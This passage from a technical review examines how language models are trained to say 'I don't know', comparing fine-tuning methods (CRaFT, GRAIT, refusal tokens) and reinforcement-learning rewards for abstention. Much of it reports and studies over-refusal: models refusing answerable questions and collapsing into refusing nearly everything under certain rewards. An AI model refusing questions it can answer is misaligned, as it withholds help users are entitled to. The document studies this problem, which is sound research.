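A model that fits its training data closely will refuse a question about as often as similar questions were refused in that data. If four out of five were refused, the probability of refusing is about 0.8, and a model that always gives its most probable response will refuse every time.

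Zhu and colleagues used four refusal examples for every answered one in all their refusal training sets, although one of their models, LLaMA3-8B, could already answer two thirds of MMLU's exam questions correctly before this training. They don't report results for any other ratio, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the over-refusal comes from it.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model on labels borrowed from Baichuan2-7B, a high proportion of which were refusals. The model refused 89% of the test questions, including 81% of those it knew the answers to. The high proportion of refusals may not be the only reason, because borrowed labels are also wrong more often than a model's own.

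Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) provide cleaner evidence in *Refusal Tokens*. They trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for reasons such as missing information or a false premise. Safety is one of the dataset's five categories. The test includes 379 contrast questions, which resemble these requests but deserve an answer. The model refused 1.3% of the contrast questions when trained on the conversations alone, and 31.8% when the refusals were added. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples with proper answers lowered the rate to 18.2%.

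In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model on an ordinary instruction set plus 2,000 refusals of questions that were unclear about time or concerned events after the model's training text ended. The model then refused about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none, although trivia has little to do with recent events. Even 200 refusals had a noticeable effect. The increase disappeared when every refusal was paired with an answered question about an event the model could know about.

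These contrast examples reduce over-refusal even though they are similar questions with opposite labels, which Zhu and colleagues define as a static conflict. The conflict is probably harmless here because the model can use a date in the question to tell which label is right. The wording of the two composer questions gives no such clue, so the model would have to rely on some internal sign of what it knows. Opposite labels on similar questions seem to do harm only when the model can't find the difference that determines the label.

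### Labels that go out of date

Developers usually label the questions once, before training. But training changes which questions a model can answer, so partway through, the model may be able to answer a question still labeled "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict.

To find such questions, they fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers almost perfectly, which should teach it no new facts, and then test the copy on the whole training set. They call this rehearsal training. With LLaMA3-8B and 1,000 rehearsal questions, correctness rose on 69% of the 5,175 MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5.

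This evidence is weaker than it looks because any rise counts, even one from 0.10 to 0.11, which leaves the question unknown. Among the other 8,867 questions, where correctness started at 0.5 or more, it rose on only 13%. If correctness rises mostly where it started low, the copy may only be giving less extreme probabilities, without having become able to answer anything new.

On TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, so a small shift in probability often leaves it unchanged. Correctness rose on only 12% of the questions where it started below 0.5. Dynamic conflicts probably exist, but they seem to affect a small minority of open questions.

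### How CRaFT chooses its examples

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to remove both kinds of conflict from the training set. It works as follows:

1. Test the starting model on every question to get its correctness *μ* and certainty *σ*.
2. Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 questions that the model answers almost perfectly, then test the copy to get its correctness *μ̃* on every question. The change is Δ*μ* = *μ̃* − *μ*.
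3. Choose a correctness threshold. Questions at or above it are candidates to keep their answers. Questions below it are candidates for refusal if Δ*μ* is negative. Drop the rest, because the model seems to be learning to answer them.
4. From the first group, keep the questions with the highest certainty. From the second, keep those with the lowest certainty and replace their answers with "I don't know".
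5. Fine-tune the starting model, not the rehearsed copy, on the result.

For multiple-choice questions, *μ* is the probability the model gives to the right option, and certainty is

*σ* = Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the options. With four options, *σ* is −1.39 when all are equally likely and 0 when the model puts all its probability on one. For open questions, the model gives ten answers. *μ* is the share that match the reference, and *σ* is the average similarity between pairs of answers, as judged by a small separate model.

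The printed formulas differ from these in two places. The formula for certainty has a minus sign in front, which turns it into entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the text, the quantity is negative entropy and ranges from −ln 4 to 0 for four options, so the sign must be a slip. The formula for Δ*μ* subtracts the starting model's certainty from the copy's correctness, but in the appendix Δ*μ* is the change in correctness.

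Step 4 discards many questions whose labels would be hard to learn. If the model answers a question correctly seven times in ten, with one rival answer, its certainty is fairly low, so the question probably won't be among the examples it is trained to answer. A question that gets the same wrong answer all ten times has the highest possible certainty and won't be among the examples it is trained to refuse, so CRaFT doesn't try to teach the model to refuse its most confident errors. That may be sensible, since Cheang and colleagues found that training on associated errors, which resemble correct answers inside the model, hardly helped. But a model trained with CRaFT could score better without making fewer of these errors.

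If the software follows the printed rule, step 3 oddly drops the open questions that the model most clearly doesn't know. When a model gets a question wrong all ten times, its correctness is 0 and can't fall further, so Δ*μ* can't be negative and CRaFT drops the question.

The published counts for MMLU are also inconsistent. At most about 1,600 questions would qualify for refusal with LLaMA3-8B at a threshold of 0.5, but a set of 5,000 examples with four refusals per answer needs 4,000. Zhu and colleagues must have used a higher threshold, repeated some questions or trained on fewer refusals than they state.

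### What CRaFT gained and lost

The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B. Fine-tuning used other MMLU questions for the MMLU test and TriviaQA for the Natural Questions test, which is therefore out-of-domain. "Plain refusal training" labels questions only by whether the model answers them correctly, and "prompt" means that the untrained model is allowed to say "I don't know".

| | MMLU: right | wrong | refused | Natural Questions: right | wrong | refused |
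|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% |
| Prompt | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 38.6% | 30.3% |
| Plain refusal training | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but on MMLU it refused more than twice as many questions as plain refusal training. It gave 10.6 points fewer correct answers, though it also gave 12.0 points fewer wrong ones.

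These extra refusals were much better targeted than random ones would have been. If the plainly trained model had refused another 22.6% of the questions, chosen at random from those it answered, it would have lost about 17 points of correct answers and avoided about 6 points of errors. CRaFT lost fewer correct answers and avoided twice as many errors. This exchange improves the expected score only if the user's answer threshold is above about 0.47.

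CRaFT also did better than the prompt on MMLU, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

In seven of eight comparisons across two models and four test sets, CRaFT gave both fewer correct answers and fewer wrong answers than plain refusal training. The trade-off was clearly good with LLaMA2-7B, where correct answers fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points and wrong answers fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Adding certainty without the rehearsal step partly tests whether static conflict causes over-refusal. Both models then refused nearly twice as often on MMLU as they did after plain training, but somewhat less often on TriviaQA. Removing static conflicts evidently doesn't reduce refusals consistently. With LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, certainty alone also lowered the Truthful Helpfulness Score, the measure Zhu and colleagues prefer, from 18.8 to 12.8.

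On Natural Questions, LLaMA3-8B did better with the prompt than with either kind of training. With the prompt, it was right on 44.6% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 40.3% when it answered everything, 40.9% after CRaFT and 40.2% after plain refusal training. Both trained models refused more than half of the questions, yet their remaining answers were only about as accurate as the starting model's. With LLaMA2-7B, however, CRaFT scored 6.5 on the Truthful Helpfulness Score, compared with 4.8 for the prompt and 4.7 for plain refusal training.

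Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no refusals in the data, also damaged LLaMA3-8B's answers. Afterwards, it was right on only 30% of the Natural Questions it answered. Over-refusal therefore can't fully explain why this model gives fewer correct answers after refusal training. Some of the lost correct answers have probably become wrong answers rather than refusals, and the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show how many were lost each way.

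### Weighing examples by their gradients

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) chooses refusal examples by using gradients to estimate how each one will affect the model. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

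Let *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ be the gradients of examples *a* and *b*, and let *η* be the step size. After one step of training on *a*,

change in the loss on *b* ≈ −*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

The aim is to make refusals more likely on unknown questions and correct answers more likely on known ones. Written as an objective, this is to minimise

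average change in the loss for "I don't know" on unknown questions + average change in the loss for the correct answer on known questions.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues then assume that whatever makes the correct answer to a known question less likely makes a refusal more likely by the same amount, measured in loss. This lets them express both parts through refusals. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient for answering question *x* with "I don't know", *G*ᵤ its average over unknown questions and *G*ₖ its average over known questions. They compute two scores for each refusal example:

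refusal influence = *g*(*x*) · *G*ᵤ,

stable influence = *g*(*x*) · (*G*ᵤ − *G*ₖ).

Refusal influence estimates how much training on *x* teaches the model to refuse unknown questions. Stable influence subtracts from that estimate how much the same training teaches the model to refuse known questions.

GRAIT keeps the refusal examples with the highest refusal influence. It then gives each a weight in the training loss,

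weight = exp(stable influence/0.05) ÷ the average of this quantity over the chosen refusals,

so the average weight is 1. If one example's stable influence is 0.05 higher than another's, it counts about 2.7 times as much. The answered examples are simply the questions with the highest correctness, and all have a weight of 1.

The table compares GRAIT with CRaFT:

| | CRaFT: right | wrong | GRAIT: right | wrong |
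|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 43.9% | 36.4% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 53.3% | 9.6% | 50.4% | 6.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 47.8% | 28.1% | 43.6% | 18.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 57.8% | 27.7% | 55.3% | 18.3% |

In three of the four rows, GRAIT reduced errors by more than nine points and correct answers by 0.4 to 4.2 points. With LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, it reduced correct answers slightly more than errors.

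The TriviaQA figures for CRaFT differ from those in its original paper because Zhu, Jiang and colleagues retrained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In the original paper, Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights, and LLaMA3-8B got 43.5% right and 10.9% wrong with CRaFT, compared with 57.8% and 27.7% with LoRA. The training method made more difference than the choice of examples. The original version of CRaFT has a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score than GRAIT on TriviaQA with both models.

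Neither method did well on Natural Questions. With LLaMA3-8B, GRAIT got 21.9% right and 38.8% wrong, while the prompt got 31.1% right and 38.6% wrong. The prompt also scored higher than GRAIT with LLaMA2-7B. In the same experiments, refusal training also lowered accuracy without causing refusals. After plain refusal training with LoRA, LLaMA3-8B answered every question in Natural Questions but got only 25.1% right, down from 40.3% before training.

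How much do the gradients contribute? The weighting step, which is the part of GRAIT meant to reduce over-refusal, raised correct answers by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across the eight comparisons. The choice of answered examples, which uses no gradients, mattered much more. With LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues kept the rest of the method and changed only which known questions went into the training set:

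| Answered examples | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correctness | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Lowest correctness | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

With random answered examples, GRAIT's Truthful Helpfulness Score was 20.0, no better than the 20.4 of plain refusal training.

This experiment also counts against the idea that static conflict causes over-refusal. Known questions with the lowest correctness should resemble the unknown ones most, so training on them should create the most conflict, but the model trained on them refused least. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similar questions weakened its ability to learn refusal. On MMLU, at least, conflicting labels seem to make a model refuse too little, and cleaner data seem to make it refuse more, including questions it could have answered.

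The choice of answered examples changed the refusal rate fourfold here, a larger effect than the theory behind GRAIT predicts. The theory assumes that the gradients for correct answers and for refusals are nearly at right angles, so training on answered examples should hardly affect refusals. A measurement with LLaMA2-7B supported this assumption on average.

The training examples that best teach a model to refuse what it doesn't know are mostly the same ones that make it refuse what it does know, which helps explain why over-refusal is so persistent. Across refusal examples from MMLU, influence on refusing unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with influence on refusing known ones. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

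### Setting the balance after training

If training can't completely separate known from unknown questions, a developer can still choose which kind of mistake the model makes more often. With the methods above, changing that choice means training another model. Jain and colleagues avoid this with refusal tokens. They start every training response with one of two special tokens, depending on whether it is a refusal or an answer. The trained model then outputs one of these tokens before the rest of its response, and the probability of the refusal token shows how likely the model is to refuse.

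The developer sets a cut-off *T* between 0 and 1, and a program inserts the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds *T*. A lower cut-off produces more refusals. For example, the model with a low cut-off was asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man" and pointed out that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high cut-off it answered 1952.

R-Tuning's "I am sure" can serve the same purpose, but the model has to write its answer first. The refusal token needs only one step of computation.

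Even without a cut-off, training with a refusal token reduced refusals of contrast questions, but only when the training data included contrast examples. With those examples in the data, the model refused 13.3% of contrast questions when trained with the token and 18.2% when trained without it. Without those examples, the rates were 32.9% with the token and 31.8% without it.

A single cut-off affects every kind of refusal. Setting *T* to 0.1 raised refusals in all the categories that call for them, but also raised refusals of contrast questions from 13.3% to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a separate token for each of CoCoNot's five categories, and applied the cut-off of 0.1 to two of them: questions with no definite answer and requests that treat the model as a person. Correct refusals rose from 85.6% to 93.6% in the first category and from 85.2% to 90.1% in the second. Refusals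 of contrast questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%, which is one extra question. They chose this cut-off using the test questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

The token doesn't fully control the response. In 46 of the 323 cases where the model output the answer token, it still refused. The token's probability also doesn't reliably estimate how often the model will refuse, although a simple rescaling made the estimate more accurate. A developer would need to test several cut-offs on separate questions and pick the one that scores best at the chosen answer threshold.

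The evidence has a bigger gap for factual questions, because Jain and colleagues label examples by the type of question, not by whether the model can answer it. Developers could use the same tokens to mark whether the model knows the answer, but the experiments don't show how well a token's probability would then separate known questions from unknown ones.

### Refusal when the documents don't help

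Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Ideally, a model given useless documents would answer from its own knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* shows that such documents often make the model refuse instead, and that R-Tuning makes this problem worse.

The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B and Chinese factual questions. A question counted as known if the model usually answered it correctly without documents. One version of the model was trained with the replacement form of R-Tuning. Another was trained with in-context fine-tuning, in which every training question came with irrelevant documents and the model learned to answer if it knew the answer anyway and to refuse if it didn't.

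The table shows how many known and unknown questions each version refused. The figures for known questions are published, and those for unknown questions are calculated from the published refusal rates.

| | No documents: known | unknown | Ten irrelevant documents: known | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 5% | 36% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 11% | 28% | 68% | 76% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 4% | 17% | 27% | 58% |

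With irrelevant documents, the untrained model refused known and unknown questions at almost the same rate, so its refusals barely depended on what it knew. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates but separated them only slightly. In-context fine-tuning did much better, presumably because it had trained the model to ignore such documents.

That practice hurt performance when one of the ten documents did contain the answer. The untrained model gave a correct answer or a proper refusal on 86% of questions, the R-Tuning version on 83% and the in-context version on 79%. The in-context version refused 17% of the known questions even though a document contained the answer. A version trained on both helpful and irrelevant documents refused none of them, but when given only irrelevant documents, it also refused hardly any unknown questions. None of these versions was best in every situation.

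The study then combined training with a separate check on uncertainty. The simplest check withholds an answer if the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. With irrelevant documents this caused a lot of over-refusal, because the documents raise uncertainty on known questions too. The study therefore proposes a rule with two stages:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty without documents, *U*₀, and with them, *U*₁. If *U*₀ is low, the model probably knows the answer by itself. The difference *U*₁ − *U*₀ shows whether the documents help or get in the way. From these two values, decide whether to rely on the model's own knowledge, on the documents or on neither.
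2. Apply the refusal threshold only if neither seems to be enough.

When the model can reliably answer a question from memory, *U*₀ is low, so under the two-stage rule it no longer refuses just because irrelevant documents make it less certain. The version trained on irrelevant documents refused 46% of known questions with the simple threshold and 18% with the two-stage rule, while its combined share of correct answers and proper refusals rose from 67% to 73%. The untrained model's refusals of known questions also fell, from 77% to 28%.

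The main comparison used only irrelevant documents, so ignoring them was always the right choice. This favours a rule that checks the model's uncertainty without them. The rule also needs more computation, because it estimates uncertainty twice, once with documents and once without. The study usually bases each estimate on the agreement among 16 sampled answers, so the rule could require 32 answers per question, compared with a single response from a model that refuses by itself.

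## Can reinforcement learning set a better balance?

Refusal-aware fine-tuning uses labels that developers usually fix before training, so a model may be learning to refuse a question that it has since become able to answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels. The model responds to each training question several times, a program or another model scores the responses, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Because the scores apply to the model's current responses, a model that starts getting a question right is rewarded for answering it, without anyone having to relabel the question.

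The idea of scoring abstentions separately from errors predates current language models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2019 work on question answering. Xu and colleagues introduced an early version for large language models, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), in 2024. According to *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), RLKF samples a model's answers in advance to see how consistently it gets each question right, then uses the results to rank correct answers, refusals and errors. In that form, it still depends on a test made before training, while later methods score new responses throughout training.

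### What ordinary reward does to refusal

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing for any other response. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Training cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable maths word problems from 30% to 8%. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

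Every training problem had an answer, so the model never earned points for refusing but sometimes earned them for attempting an answer. Right-or-wrong benchmarks create the same incentive to guess, but here training directly changes the model's weights in response to it.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a number, and gave a point for refusing those. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

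The result for factual questions is less impressive than it looks. All the answerable test questions were about maths, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have done just as well. Also, the reward depends on whether the question has an answer, so a model can't learn from it to refuse an answerable question that it would get wrong.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the earlier scoring rule at an answer threshold of 0.5, with every score doubled. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above 50%. If the reward for abstaining is *a* instead of 0, answering is better only when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (1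 + *a*)/2.

TruthRL trains with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An abstention always gets a reward of 0, so its advantage depends on the rest of the group. It is positive if wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

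Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had another language model grade the answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt. "Binary reward" gives −1 for both abstentions and errors. R-Tuning here means the replacement form.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
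| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL produced 3.7 points fewer correct answers but 20.1 points fewer errors, a result almost any user would prefer. Both trained models gave more correct answers than the untrained model, so that gain comes from reinforcement learning in general.

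Without documents, correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0% on average across CRAG and three other question sets, while errors fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. The trained model did worse on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. It got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so with this penalty for errors it would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Two further experiments bear on whether it helps to score the model's current behavior. In the first, Wei and colleagues used fixed labels to mark the questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and gave +1 for abstaining on them. This made the model slightly worse on both counts, with 54.6% right and 21.9% wrong, and they suggest that the labels had gone out of date. In the second, they trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 6.8 points. When they used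 new pairs from the current model in each round, it reached 28.0 in the third round and then dropped to 19.0. TruthRL reached 37.2. The second experiment also changed the training algorithm, so it is weaker evidence.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
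| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure balance as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what that reward trains the model to maximize. For a user whose answer threshold is above about 0.63, the model trained with +0.5 is better.

### How a model learns to refuse everything

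Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times under the ternary reward, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

Learning to say "I don't know" is right for a hard question. But the model uses the same words for every question, so making them more likely on hard questions can also make them more likely on easy ones. Learning the correct answer to one question does much less to help the model answer another.

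If the model later abstains all eight times, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if it could have answered correctly, because none of its responses earned a point for answering.

A different problem arises when all eight responses are answers. Suppose two are right and six are wrong, and the developer uses the scoring rule that gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.5 the mean is −0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. At *t* = 0.9 the mean is −0.65, but the differences are still 0.75 and 0.25. Terven and colleagues point out that a harsher penalty for errors cancels out unless the group also contains an abstention.

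Gao and colleagues observed the collapse when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Accuracy also dropped early with larger batches, but less severely. Groups with only errors and abstentions were the most common of those that could teach the model about abstaining.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain mathematically why a model can get stuck there. Let *v* be the model's leaning towards answering, so that it answers with probability

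σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)).

The reward changes *v* at a rate proportional to σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so learning is about 250 times slower in the second case.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty, and might expect it to pull the model back. Che and colleagues show that its pull on *v* is proportional to

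σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)) × (*v* − *v*₀),

where *v*₀ is the starting value. The same factor therefore weakens the reward and the penalty together.

Their collapse law applies when answering every question would lose points on average and the questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(training time). A developer who watches only the average reward could mistake this collapse for steady improvement.

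To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it could usually answer correctly and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 separate questions that it could usually answer correctly, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, the median stayed at 1, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

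A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered. Both models came from the same family. Che and colleagues chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. They also restricted the model's first token to either answer or refuse, so free-form refusals might behave differently.

GRPO can also change the confidence threshold the developer intended. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, so that the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If seven of the eight responses in a group are abstentions, the only answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. These values are the same for any penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In such groups, GRPO therefore favors answering whenever the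 model is more than 50% likely to be right.

This doesn't affect TruthRL, because its threshold is already 50%. Che and colleagues suggest that it also avoided collapse because answering everything didn't lose points on its training data. The published results fit this explanation. The untrained Llama model was right on 53% of the CRAG questions it answered with documents, but on only 41% of the Natural Questions it answered without documents in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

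When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade answers in TruthRL, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. A rule that rejects valid answers for their wording makes the model seem less accurate than it is, so answering may have earned less reward than abstaining.

### A small change in reward

In January 2026, Jha and colleagues showed how much can depend on the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

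| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so never abstaining is the sensible policy. Granite's abrupt change at 0 also makes sense. Before training, it got 47% of the questions right, so answering everything earned slightly more reward than abstaining at −0.25 and slightly less at 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, above the highest threshold in the table, and never collapsed. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

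On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, too rarely for reinforcement learning to build on. After reinforcement learning alone, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". Reinforcement learning then gave 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstentions. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 46% right, but the model trained with reinforcement learning alone got almost twice as many right as the one fine-tuned first.

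Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a more extreme case with search agents, models that look up information in several steps before answering. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent trained with no reward for abstaining got 49% right. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent abstained 99.9% of the time and got nothing right, even though answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%.

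The collapse law doesn't explain this result if the agent could already answer more than 5% of the questions at the start. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably helps explain it. If six responses earn 0 and two abstentions earn 0.05, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the same as when the rewards differ by a full point. Many groups may have rewards like these early in training, when the agent is still bad at searching. An agent that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples didn't collapse, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining.

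### Letting the reward follow the question

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, changes the reward according to what the rest of the group achieves:

| | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response in the group is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response is correct | none | +1 | −1 |

This makes the threshold for answering depend on the other responses. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, each with probability *p* of being right. Answering has an average reward of 2*p* − 1. Abstaining gets +1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − *p*)⁷ − 1. Answering therefore has the higher average reward when *p* > (1 − *p*)⁷, or when *p* is above about 20%. If only one of the others attempts an answer, the threshold rises to 50%. If none does, abstaining always gets +1.

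The reward thus encourages a model that still answers questions to keep doing so, but it does not lead a model that has almost stopped answering to start again. Gao and colleagues address this by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so on those questions, groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect on training. In the second stage, every question uses the rewards in the table.

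These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, without documents:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the ternary reward but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better when the answer threshold is below 0.6. On biomedical questions, which were not in the training data, the trade-off was much better, with 18.7 points more correct answers and 5.5 points more wrong ones.

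With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, however, KARL produced 14.4 points more correct answers than the ternary reward, but also 19.1 points more errors. Gao and colleagues still rank KARL far ahead there, 51.3 to 26.0, because they use the Rely score. A model that always abstains gets a Rely score of 0, and no model can score lower, so Rely can't show when a model's answers do more harm than good. The ternary reward scores higher in this comparison if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, 6.8 to 2.1, and KARL scores higher in the other seven.

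The two stages also need the right mixture of rewards. When Gao and colleagues used only the ordinary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention because none of the sampled responses was an abstention.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the ternary reward but adjust the advantage of each abstention. They estimate the model's chance of being right from the group itself,

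*p̂* = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers),

and add *λ*(1 − 2*p̂*) to the advantage, usually with *λ* = 1. In the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, *p̂* is 0, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. In a group with five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, *p̂* is 0.71, and the advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87.

The method adjusts the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions raises the group's mean reward, which weakens the signal from the few correct answers. With the higher reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

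TIAR is an odd remedy for collapse, because it pushes hardest towards abstention in the groups that cause collapse. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, since training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions. The gains were also small. TIAR had a higher abstain F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what we would expect by chance, and each result comes from a single run. Pan, Zhao and colleagues report the best F1 in five of six categories, but their table supports this only if we count ties and categories where TIAR leads with just one of two models. They also call TIAR's average F1 of 71.9 the highest, but elsewhere report 72.45 for the ternary reward.

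Zhang, Fan and colleagues report a clearer improvement. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers each question correctly. If that share is *p* (or 0.05, if *p* is lower), the basic reward for abstaining is

1 − *p*^*γ*,

where *γ*, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. At *γ* = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with *p* = 0.05 and 0.13 on one with *p* = 0.5, and answering pays above about 25%. During training, the reward falls if the model abstains more than expected and rises if it abstains less.

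For the agent that had first learned to search, this method lowered correct answers from 55.2% to 52.9% and wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave almost the same share of wrong answers (27.3%) but only 48.8% correct answers. The agent trained from scratch didn't collapse either. The method brings back a test made before training, but only to set the reward's starting point. The reward then changes with the model's behaviour.

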